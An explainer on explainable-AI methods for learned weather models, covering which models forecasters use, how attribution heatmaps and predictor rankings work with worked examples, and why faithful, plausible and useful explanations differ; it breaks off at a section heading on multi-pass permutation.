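# Explainable AI for learned weather models and its usefulness to forecasters

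## Learned weather models, forecasters and the purposes of an explanation

Explainable AI refers to methods for explaining why a trained model produced a particular output. In meteorology, researchers apply these methods to learned weather models, which predict the weather, or a hazard such as hail, from patterns in past data rather than by solving physical equations. For decades, weather services relied on numerical weather prediction, in which a supercomputer starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and steps the equations of motion, heat and moisture forward in time. Learned models now run alongside these simulations and outperform them in some uses. But they replace the equations with a very long list of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for a forecast by reading those numbers.

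Meteorologists want to know why learned weather models make the forecasts they do. In October 2026 a Google DeepMind model placed the landfall of Hurricane Isaias on Florida's western Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, admired the model but was uneasy about it. "We like to know why you're getting the right answer", he said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Explanation methods are meant to show why a model made its forecast. Whether they do, and whether they help forecasters make better forecasts, are separate questions with separate evidence.

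### Three kinds of learned weather model

Some learned models use the output of a conventional weather simulation to estimate the probability of a hazard that the simulation is too coarse to represent, such as a tornado or large hail. Random forests are often used for this. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a case's input variables, called predictors, and ends in a probability. The tests might check whether instability is above a certain value or whether wind shear, the change of wind with height, is strong. A random forest averages the probabilities from hundreds of these trees, each grown from a different random sample of past cases.

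The severe-weather version of Colorado State University's Machine Learning Probabilities system (CSU-MLP) uses random forests to predict the probability of severe weather up to eight days ahead. *A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (2022) describes how its developers trained the forests on about nine years of reforecasts, matched with reports of severe weather on the same dates. Reforecasts are reruns of one fixed forecast model over past dates. These came from the global ensemble of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, whose spread indicates the uncertainty.

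Image networks are neural networks that make predictions from radar or satellite images by passing small filters over them in successive layers. LightningCast, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and NOAA, uses visible, near-infrared and long-wave infrared satellite images to give the probability of lightning in the next 60 minutes. *LightningCast version 2* (2025), from CIMSS, the Wisconsin institute behind the model, describes a version that adds radar reflectivity at the level where the air is at −10 °C, because the mixture of ice and water there is associated with imminent lightning. Explanations of image networks usually come as maps because the inputs are mostly pixels, rather than named predictors like those in a random forest.

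Global models forecast wind, temperature, pressure and humidity on a grid around the Earth. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, then repeats the process with its own predictions until the forecast reaches ten days. AIFS, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), also forecasts in steps. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the version that produces a single forecast is trained on mean-squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A sharp feature in slightly the wrong place adds more to this error than a blurred one, so this training tends to produce smooth fields at long range.

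### What is in routine use in late 2026

Forecasters use all three kinds routinely, though not every famous model is among them.

In August 2026, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research's page *Medium-range Real-time AI NWP Convective Hazard Forecasts* listed the Colorado State forests as the operational version of that product. A rainfall version went into service at the US Weather Prediction Center, according to Colorado State University's *Improving probabilistic forecasts of high-impact weather with the CSU-Machine Learning Probabilities system*. Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026) report in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance* that the Storm Prediction Center, which issues the national outlooks for severe storms, has learned models in service for tornadoes, severe wind, hail and wildfire. They add that difficulties along the way may have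 slowed the models' adoption into forecasters' workflow.

CIMSS's *LightningCast* describes extensive use of the model by National Weather Service forecasters since 2021, before it had official status. NOAA's *NCCF Product Upgrade 1.26-3.2 products* (2026), a notice dated 2 June, listed LightningCast in an upgrade to operations due to finish the next day. The notice gives only the schedule, so the model's exact status is a little less certain than its use.

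ECMWF's global model AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025 as a single forecast. An ensemble of 51 forecasts, which ECMWF runs alongside its physics-based system, followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026 ECMWF upgraded both to version 2 and stopped running the experimental learned models it had hosted, including GraphCast. In the United States, NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes an ensemble that NOAA made by training GraphCast further on its own data. NOAA combines the 31 members of this ensemble with 31 from its physics-based ensemble to make a hybrid of 62. The learned ensemble needs 9 per cent of the computing power of the physics-based one, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), which dates the launch to December 2025. A study that explains the original GraphCast therefore concerns a model closely related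 to the one American forecasters use, and its findings may or may not carry over.

Developers have also begun to feed the output of one learned model into another. The University of Oklahoma's *AI-MLP (AI-Machine Learning Probabilities)* turns the output of GraphCast and similar models into thunderstorm probabilities, with a warning not to base decisions on them. An explanation of AI-MLP can trace a storm probability back to the instability that GraphCast forecast, but explaining why GraphCast forecast that instability requires a different method.

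### The forecaster's desk

Guidance is meteorologists' term for the output a forecaster consults before issuing a forecast or warning, and there is always a lot of it. During a severe storm, a new radar scan arrives every few minutes, several storms may need attention at once, and the forecaster has perhaps a minute or two to decide whether to warn on one of them. She checks the guidance against radar, satellite images and any ground reports, looks for jumps since its last update, and recalls how it did on similar storms. She then follows, adjusts or ignores it. Hurricane specialists do similar work but have hours to do it. Dan Brown, operations chief at the US National Hurricane Center, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next. The specialists judge which models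 best capture the storm and blend them.

Forecasters often rely on a learned model for reasons other than an explanation of its predictions. For Isaias, the National Hurricane Center closely matched its forecasts to DeepMind's model. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the center's director, Michael Brennan, said it did so because the learned models were more consistent from run to run and had proved reliable so far. Nobody needed to know why the model predicted the track it did. The decision worked out well, and it sets a fairly demanding standard for explanation methods. A forecaster already has the model's track record, a comparison between runs and live radar, so an explanation has to add something to those in the time she can spare.

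### Who wants an explanation, and what for

A developer wants to find faults in the model. She has weeks to study thousands of past cases, and she can retrain the model. The most valuable explanation for her may be one that looks absurd, because it can reveal a fault she can fix, such as a hail model relying on a radar artefact. A method that gives a plausible explanation and hides the artefact has failed, because it leaves her unaware of the fault.

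A scientist who wants to learn about the atmosphere from an explanation needs the explanation to match what the model computes, and the model to have learned a real mechanism. People easily confuse these two conditions. A model can forecast well from a variable that merely correlates with the true cause, and a perfect explanation of that model would then describe that variable rather than the cause.

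A forecaster on shift has to decide whether to follow the model's output for the current storm. *Can Ingredients-Based Forecasting Be Learned?*, a study of CSU-MLP, argues that forecasters need explanations alongside the output if the guidance is to be transparent and trustworthy. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the usefulness of explanations to developers does not establish it. Explanations help a forecaster if they let her tell when the guidance is right and when it is wrong. A method that reveals a fault across thousands of storms may not do this for a single storm.

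The roles of forecaster and developer overlap somewhat. In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, McGovern reports from work with Weather Service forecasters that they question new guidance away from live operations before they rely on it. At those times a forecaster's role is closer to a developer's, and an explanation that is no help during a warning might still teach her how the model tends to behave.

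Nearly all the methods discussed here are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure explains the model after training without changing it. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a single short decision tree. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as a 60 per cent hail probability for one storm at 17:40. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many predictions, for example by ranking the predictors that matter most across five seasons. The term can be confusing because a global weather model is one that covers the globe, and its individual predictions can still have local explanations.

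### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. It is plausible if it agrees with what a meteorologist expects. It is useful if it improves the forecaster's forecasts or decisions.

An explanation can seem plausible to a forecaster and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a thunderstorm crosses a farming county at two in the morning, and a random forest gives a 10 per cent chance of large hail. The forest learned from hail reports, and people send in fewer of those at night because most of them are asleep, so the hour of the day lowers the forest's night-time probabilities. An explanation method, however, attributes the low figure to weak instability near the ground. A meteorologist would find this plausible, since the ground cools after dark and the air just above it becomes more stable. But changing only the hour, to five in the afternoon,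 raises the output to 40 per cent, while a large increase in instability hardly changes it. A forecaster who believes the explanation may let the storm pass without a warning, even though a storm that draws on warm air above the cool surface layer can still drop large hail.

Suppose another method attributes the low figure to the hour. Most meteorologists would find that explanation odd, so it is not very plausible to them. But it is faithful, and it is also useful here because a forecaster who knows where hail reports come from can see that the figure is too low and raise it.

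An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. On a May afternoon the same forest might give 60 per cent, and a faithful explanation might attribute that to high instability and strong shear, which the forecaster had already seen on her own charts. If the same explanation accompanies the forest's false alarms as often as its successes, it does not help her tell them apart.

Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness each need a different kind of test. Researchers check faithfulness against the model, which doesn't require a forecaster. They check plausibility by asking a meteorologist to look at the explanation. To establish usefulness, they have to compare the forecasts people make with and without the explanation.

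Even then it is easy to measure acceptance, or how often a forecaster follows the guidance, instead of selective reliance. Selective reliance means following the guidance when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the guidance is right 80 times, and departing from it rescues the forecast when it is wrong and spoils the forecast when it is right. A forecaster who follows it 70 per cent of the time, without discriminating between good and bad guidance, makes 62 good forecasts (56 by following good guidance and 6 by overruling bad). If an explanation persuades her to follow it 90 per cent of the time, still without discriminating, she makes 74. Persuasion alone can never take her beyond 80, which she could reach with no explanation by always following the guidance. If the explanation instead leads her to follow the guidance in 76 of the 80 cases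 where it is right and only 5 of the 20 where it is wrong, she makes 91.

### How meteorologists score a forecast

The usual measures of whether yes-or-no warnings have improved are based on counts of hits, misses and false alarms. If large hail fell from 40 storms and a forecaster warned on 50, including 30 of those 40, she had 30 hits, 10 misses and 20 false alarms.

With 30 hits, 10 misses and 20 false alarms, the probability of detection is hits divided by hits plus misses, 30/40 or 0.75. The success ratio is hits divided by hits plus false alarms, 30/50 or 0.6. Each score is easy to inflate on its own. For example, warning on every storm raises the probability of detection to 1 but sharply lowers the success ratio. The critical success index accounts for both kinds of error by dividing hits by hits plus misses plus false alarms, which gives 30/60 or 0.5. All three scores leave out storms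 that produced no hail and drew no warning. When events are rare, these cases would dominate any score that counted them. A forecaster who never warned of a tornado, for example, would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Probability forecasts need other scores, including one for reliability. Guidance is reliable, in the technical sense, if hail follows on about 30 per cent of the occasions when it gives a 30 per cent chance, and likewise for every other value. Reliability is necessary but not enough. Where hail falls on one day in ten, a forecast of 10 per cent every day is perfectly reliable but unhelpful, because it doesn't show which days are more likely to have hail.

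The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate the hail days from the rest. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The constant 10 per cent forecast scores 0.09. A model that gives 50 per cent on 20 days in every 100 and zero on the other 80 scores 0.05 if all ten hail days are among the 20.

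The Brier skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast, usually the long-term average frequency. Here it is 1 − (0.05/0.09), or about 0.44. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A forecaster with an explanation may look skilful against the long-term average and still add nothing to the guidance she was reading. An experimenter has to use the guidance as the reference to find that out.

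## How heatmap methods work on weather maps

A heatmap, or attribution map, scores each grid cell of the input for its contribution to one prediction. Cells are usually red where the input raised the output and blue where it lowered it. About six methods are in common use. Two of them can give very different maps for the same model and storm, even when both work correctly, because they calculate different things.

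Most of these methods rely on the internal structure of a neural network, which turns its inputs into a prediction through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fitted weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve. The most common curve, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals alone. A forward pass runs the network on a case. A backward pass starts at the output and works back through the layers to find how much a small change in each input would change the output. Training the network requires backward passes, so the software already exists, and one pass takes little computation.

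A random forest doesn't have a useful gradient because its output jumps when a predictor crosses a threshold and is flat everywhere else. Occlusion is the only method below that works on a forest without modification.

### Saliency, and the difference between sensitivity and attribution

A saliency map shows the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the change in the output f per unit change in the input xᵢ. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced these maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for networks that label photographs. In a linear model, the weights show which pixels matter. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and that function's weights are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three colour channels. The method requires only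 the model's gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute.

A made-up storm score could be f = 2a − b, where a is moisture and b is the strength of the cap, a warm layer aloft that stops air from rising. On a day with a = 3 and b = 1, the score is 5. The gradient is (2, −1), so one more unit of moisture would raise the score by 2 and one more unit of cap strength would lower it by 1. The gradient would be the same on a completely dry day. It describes how the score would change with moisture, not how much moisture there is.

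This is sensitivity, or what would change the forecast, whereas attribution is about what produced it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the money put in and one that returns 10 times. Putting $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second returns $115,000. Sensitivity correctly ranks the second investment higher, because an extra dollar would return more there, while attribution correctly ranks the first higher, because it produced $105,000 of the total.

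Forecasters can use sensitivity to find where a small error in the starting conditions would do most damage to the forecast, but they need the contribution of each input to understand why the hail probability is so high. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) make the same distinction for climate and weather research in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, and their tests show that a gradient map can look nothing like the true contributions.

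Gradients also vanish when a model is saturated. Suppose a model's score is f = min(a + b, 1), which cannot exceed 1, and both inputs equal 1. Because a + b is 2, a small change to either input leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is (0, 0). The saliency map is blank, even though only a and b could have raised the score from 0 to 1.

Probabilities saturate in a similar way near 0 and 100 per cent, so users often explain the raw score that the network computes before converting it to a probability. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends this. But it changes what the map means, because on the usual raw scale a rise from 98 to 99 per cent counts for as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent. A forecaster deciding whether to warn would hardly treat those rises as equal.

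### Input times gradient, and the baseline

The cheapest way to get from sensitivity to attribution is to multiply each gradient by the input itself:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the storm score at (3, 1) this gives (6, −1). Moisture contributed 6, the cap took away 1, and the two add up to the score of 5. This still takes one backward pass.

These contributions depend on a comparison that the formula doesn't show. Moisture contributed 6 compared with a day that had no moisture at all. The reference input is the baseline, written x′, and for a linear model with weights wᵢ the full formula is

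Rᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

With a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions are (6, −1), which explain why the score is 5 rather than 0. If the baseline is instead an equally moist day with no cap, (3, 0), the baseline score is 6 and the contributions are (0, −1). Moisture gets no credit because it was the same on both days, and the cap accounts for the whole drop from 6 to 5. The model and the weather are the same in both calculations, so the contributions differ only because the baseline does.

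Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, use this kind of linear example to argue that attribution is undefined without a baseline, even for a simple model. They also note that geoscientists typically did not discuss the baseline. Input times gradient always uses a baseline of zero, even if its users did not choose it deliberately.

The method also doesn't fix saturation, since an input of 1 times a gradient of 0 is still 0, and it produces sudden jumps. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes max(x − 10, 0). When x is 9.9, the output is 0 and x gets no credit. When x is 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the method assigns a credit of 10.1 to x and −10 to the unit's constant. On a weather map, this could produce a hard edge where a field crosses a threshold, even though the forecast barely changes there.

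### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging the gradient over the whole route from the baseline to the input, instead of taking it only at the end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the contribution of input i as

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline (t = 0) to the actual input (t = 1). For min(a + b, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the points on the line are (t, t). The gradient is (1, 1) in the first half, where a + b is below 1, and (0, 0) in the second half, where the score has reached its limit. The average is 0.5 for each input. Multiplying it by the distance each input moved, which is 1, gives each input 0.5.

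The contributions add up to 1, exactly the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general and lets users check the arithmetic. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. With five points in the example (t = 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1), the gradient is 1 at only two of them, so each input gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, each input gets 0.48. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to check the total and add points if it falls short. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a saliency map, and it needs the model's gradient and a baseline.

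The straight-line path is also a choice. If a rises from 0 to 1 before b does, a gets all the credit and b gets none, and the contributions still add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness but may lose this symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method meeting certain requirements. They then give different lists of requirements that only integrated gradients meets.

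Attribution methods that meet reasonable requirements can still give different answers. Suppose a storm score is the smaller of two ingredients, min(a, b), with a = 1, b = 3 and a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, because b is never the smaller value on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method, which averages each ingredient's contribution over the orders in which they could be added, gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". A meteorologist might prefer integrated gradients when looking for the limiting factor and Shapley when listing what the storm needed.

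### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each one added to the total. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and carries on until all the credit has reached the input. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the credit that unit j already has, zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight connecting it to j, and zⱼ is everything that arrives at j, including the constant. For 2a − b at (3, 1) the amounts arriving are 6 and −1, and the rule returns (6, −1).

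The division causes trouble when positive and negative amounts nearly cancel. If a unit with a credit of 1 receives 6 and −5.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares are 60 and −59. A common remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator. Adding 0.1 reduces the shares to 30 and −29.5, but they now add up to 0.5, so half of the credit is lost. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes the purpose of ε as absorbing credit where the contributions are weak or contradictory.

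LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, and it needs access to every layer and a rule for every kind of unit. Ancona and colleagues found that the basic rule fails to give meaningful maps with the sigmoid and the softplus, two smooth alternatives to the ReLU whose output is not zero when their input is zero. They also proved that in a network with only ReLU curves, the ε-rule gives the same result as input times gradient if ε is small enough to ignore, so agreement between the two methods' maps on such a network doesn't confirm either map. LRP also has the same zero baseline and problem with saturation.

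Another version counts only the positive amounts at each step. For 2a − b at (3, 1), it gives moisture the whole score of 5 and the cap nothing. The maps look cleaner, but every cell gets the same sign as the prediction. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes show that cells that lowered the output can appear to have raised it.

LRP can also give different maps for two networks that always make the same forecast. Sundararajan and colleagues prove this with a small example, and the function min(a + b, 1) is another. One network computes it as 1 − max(1 − a − b, 0). Another computes max(a + b, 0) − max(a + b − 1, 0), which is equal when a and b are not negative. At (1, 1) the positive-only rule gives (0, 0) for the first network and (0.5, 0.5) for the second. Retraining a model could therefore change its maps without changing its forecasts. Gradients and integrated gradients do not have this problem,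 because they depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it.

### Deep SHAP

A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for a map. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a fast approximation, Deep SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced.

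DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and records the value of every unit in each run. It then works backwards like LRP, but divides up the differences between the two runs instead of the values. In the network that computes 1 − h, where the hidden unit h is max(1 − a − b, 0), h is 0 at (1, 1), so LRP gives it no credit and none reaches a or b. DeepLIFT compares this with the reference (0, 0), where h is 1. The fall in h from 1 to 0 raises the output by 1, and a and b contribute equally to that fall, so each gets 0.5.

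At each step backwards through the network, DeepLIFT uses a multiplier, which is the contribution divided by the change in the unit. Deep SHAP replaces these with multipliers calculated from Shapley values for small pieces of the network. It uses the average input as the reference unless the user supplies a different one. This shortcut is valid if the inputs are independent of one another and the model is linear, and neither is true of a weather network. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a survey of these methods, therefore describes DeepLIFT's results as biased estimates of the Shapley values, though the method needs only a fixed number of model runs however large the map.

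Deep SHAP also needs a rule for every component of the network. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's standard rule loses completeness when a network multiplies two internal signals. They found this in gated recurrent networks. Attention layers in transformers also multiply signals, so anyone applying these rules to a recent global model should check that the contributions still sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output.

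### Grad-CAM

An image network's later layers contain feature maps, small grids that record where each learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM explains a prediction by combining the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer, instead of going all the way back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first calculate a weight αₖ for each feature map Aₖ by averaging the gradient of the output over all the cells of that map. They then add the weighted maps together and set negative values to zero:

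L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose a lightning model has two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the maps have values of 4 and 1 scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell with values of 1 and 5 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which the method sets to 0. The heatmap therefore shows the parts of the image that supported the prediction but not the parts that counted against it.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It works for any output that has a gradient, but only in networks with convolutional layers. Its maps are coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. If the input is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 pixels, or 32 km on a satellite image with 2 km pixels, which is wide enough to contain a whole thunderstorm. Because the network has already mixed its input channels by the layer Grad-CAM uses, the map can show where the evidence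 was but not whether it came from the infrared channel or the radar.

### Occlusion

The most direct method is to cover part of the input and see what happens to the forecast. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball was still visible the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In the version that changes one input at a time, the contribution is

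Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to the baseline value)

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model, so it also works on random forests and on models that an outside company runs. However, it is slow. Each temperature map in *Carefully choose the baseline* has 10,512 grid cells, so covering them one at a time would take 10,513 model runs, including one for the original map.

Patch size also affects the result. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with squares of several sizes and found that only the larger ones picked out the main subject. A small patch misses anything that the rest of the image can replace. For example, min(a + b, 1) equals 1 when a and b are both 1, and it stays at 1 if either is set to zero, so occluding one input at a time assigns zero importance to both.

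Grad-CAM has no result for the two worked examples, since they have no feature maps. The other methods give these contributions for a and b, using a baseline of zero wherever the method requires one:

| Method | 2a − b at (3, 1) | min(a + b, 1) at (1, 1) | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with its sign | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | one backward pass |
| Input times gradient | (6, −1) | (0, 0) | one backward pass |
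| Integrated gradients | (6, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| LRP, basic rule | (6, −1) | (0, 0) | one backward pass |
| LRP, positive-only rule | (5, 0) | (0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), depending on the network | one backward pass |
| Deep SHAP | (6, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | one backward pass per reference |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | (6, −1) | (0, 0) | one forward pass per input, plus one |

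The second example also shows why better engineering won't remove these differences. Removing a or b alone doesn't change the score, but removing both changes it by 1. To match all three results, the contributions of a and b would each have to be 0 and still add up to 1, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that none of the contribution methods they analysed, which include DeepLIFT but not Deep SHAP, can match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. In practice, the methods are good at different things. When Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, following occlusion's ranking had the larger effect for about the first 20 deletions, and following the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect after that.

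### What weather data changes

Researchers developed most of these methods on photographs, and several of their habits don't carry over to weather maps.

Weather fields vary smoothly, so neighbouring grid cells have nearly the same value. Suppose the temperature anomalies (departures from the long-term average) in two adjacent cells, a and b, are both 3. The models 2a − b, a, b and (a + b)/2 all give 3. As long as neighbours stay this similar, the four models forecast equally well and are hard to distinguish using the training data. However, the two cells' contributions, measured from a zero baseline, are (6, −3), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Each pair is faithful to its own model, but a meteorologist would not find a physical reason for the red cell (6) next to the blue one (−3) in the first. The total over the two cells is 3 in every case, which suggests that contributions summed over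 a region are safer to interpret than individual cells.

Smoothness also affects methods that alter the input. Covering one cell has little effect if the cells around it carry the same information, but covering a large patch creates a sharp edge that looks like a front, and the network may react to the edge. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. It has a related problem, because independent noise in every cell produces fields that never occur in the atmosphere.

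A photograph has three colour channels, but a weather model may take in dozens or hundreds of variables at every grid cell. These variables have different units, which affect the size of their gradients. Suppose an output changes by 0.02 per kelvin of temperature and 0.001 per pascal of pressure, and that temperature typically varies by 5 K and pressure by 500 Pa. The temperature gradient is 20 times as large, but a typical change in pressure moves the output by 0.5 and a typical change in temperature by only 0.1. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest gradient over the colour channels. Doing the same with weather variables would mostly reflect the choice of units unless the developers had first put the variables on a common scale.

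Contributions don't have this problem because they are all in the units of the output. Adding them over the variables can still hide opposing effects, since 0.3 from humidity and −0.3 from wind cancel and leave the cell blank. A separate map for each variable would show both, but a forecaster with a minute or two to decide on a warning can't read a hundred maps.

Many weather models also predict a quantity rather than a category. Mamalakis and colleagues argue in *Carefully choose the baseline* that a single baseline containing no information is enough for a classifier, because the classes already provide the comparison. A forecast of 4 cm hail has no built-in alternative, so someone must decide whether to explain why it is 4 cm rather than none, or rather than the 2 cm typical of similar storms. The two maps may highlight different regions. A global model forecasts a whole field at once,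 so the user must also pick one number to explain, such as the temperature over one city on day three. The positive-only version of LRP is especially awkward for predicted quantities because the sign of the contributions depends on the units. A forecast of −5 °C gives a map with no positive contributions, and the same forecast in kelvin gives one with no negative contributions.

The last difference is the meaning of zero. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it signifies the absence of objects. Temperature cannot be absent in this way. Zero is the melting point of ice in degrees Celsius, calm in wind speed, and an exactly average day in a field of anomalies. Input times gradient and LRP always give an input of zero no credit, so if a model takes in unscaled wind speed, they cannot show that a fog forecast depended on calm wind. Many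 developers rescale each variable so that its average becomes zero. The two methods then compare the day with average conditions and give no credit to average values.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. The average of many radar images is a faint smear that doesn't resemble any real day, and the training data may contain nothing like it. A real case, such as a similar storm that produced no hail, is at least physically possible, but the heatmap then depends on which storm the user picks.

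## Predictor rankings and Shapley values when predictors are correlated

When a model takes named predictors instead of images, its explanation is usually a ranked list of predictors or a bar chart of what each one added to a single forecast. These are easier to read than heatmaps, but they become unreliable when predictors are correlated, and weather predictors nearly always are. Warm air can hold more moisture, strong updrafts go with high radar reflectivity, and developers often feed a model several versions of the same quantity.

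A ranking can also measure either a predictor's relevance, which is how much it moves the model's output, or its importance, which is how much it adds to the model's skill. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*. They trained a random forest to predict frozen roads an hour ahead. The number of days between the forecast date and 10 January tied for the most relevant predictor, yet its importance was less than half that of surface temperature. The date helps the model rule out ice in months such as October, but is a poor guide to which January nights will bring it.

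### Shuffling one predictor at a time

Permutation importance measures how much skill a model loses without the information in one predictor. The developer scores the model on a large set of cases, then shuffles the values of one predictor, such as instability, so that each storm gets another storm's value. She scores the model again without retraining it, and the increase in error is instability's importance. She then restores the original values and repeats the process for the next predictor. Meteorologists call this version single-pass. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001, but it works on any model.

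Suppose a linear model forecasts storm intensity as f = x, where x is a standardised instability measure (rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1). Shuffling x gives each storm another storm's value, x′, which raises the mean squared error by the average of (x − x′)². This average is 2 because x and x′ are independent and each has a variance of 1. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove more generally, in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, that for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a predictor with coefficient β raises the mean squared error by 2β² times the predictor's variance.

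Now the developer adds a second instability measure, which uses a slightly deeper layer of air and has a correlation of 0.99 with the original. The retrained model splits the coefficient and gives each measure 0.5, which some common training penalties encourage. Its forecasts hardly change. But shuffling either measure now gives a score of only 2 × 0.25, or 0.5, a quarter of the original. The two scores add up to 1 rather than 2, even though the model depends on instability as much as it did before. To get back to 2, the developer has to shuffle both columns in the same order, so that each storm receives both values from one other storm.

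The drop can change the ranking. Suppose the model also uses wind shear, which is independent of instability, with a coefficient of 0.8. Shuffling shear then raises the error by 1.28, so shear ranks above both instability measures, although instability contributes more to the forecast. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) describe the same risk for their severe hail model in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*. Updraft and radar reflectivity share information about the storm's intensity, so the shape of the storm track or the low-level lapse rate (how fast temperature falls with height) might rank above them.

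Training may not split the weight evenly between correlated predictors either. As with neighbouring grid cells on a map, very different coefficients, such as 1 and 0 or 2 and −1, would give almost the same forecasts. The single-pass scores would be 2 and 0 for the first pair and 8 and 2 for the second. A developer who retrains her model and sees the ranking change can't conclude from that alone that the model has learned something new about storms.

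She also has to choose which cases to shuffle. Valliappa Lakshmanan and colleagues argued in 2015 for shuffling the training data, because the aim is to find out what the model relies on, not how well it generalises. The tutorial gives the example of a road model that learned to rely on temperatures below −10 °C. If temperatures in the test winter never fell below −5 °C, shuffling the test data would not reveal this.

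### Multi-pass permutation

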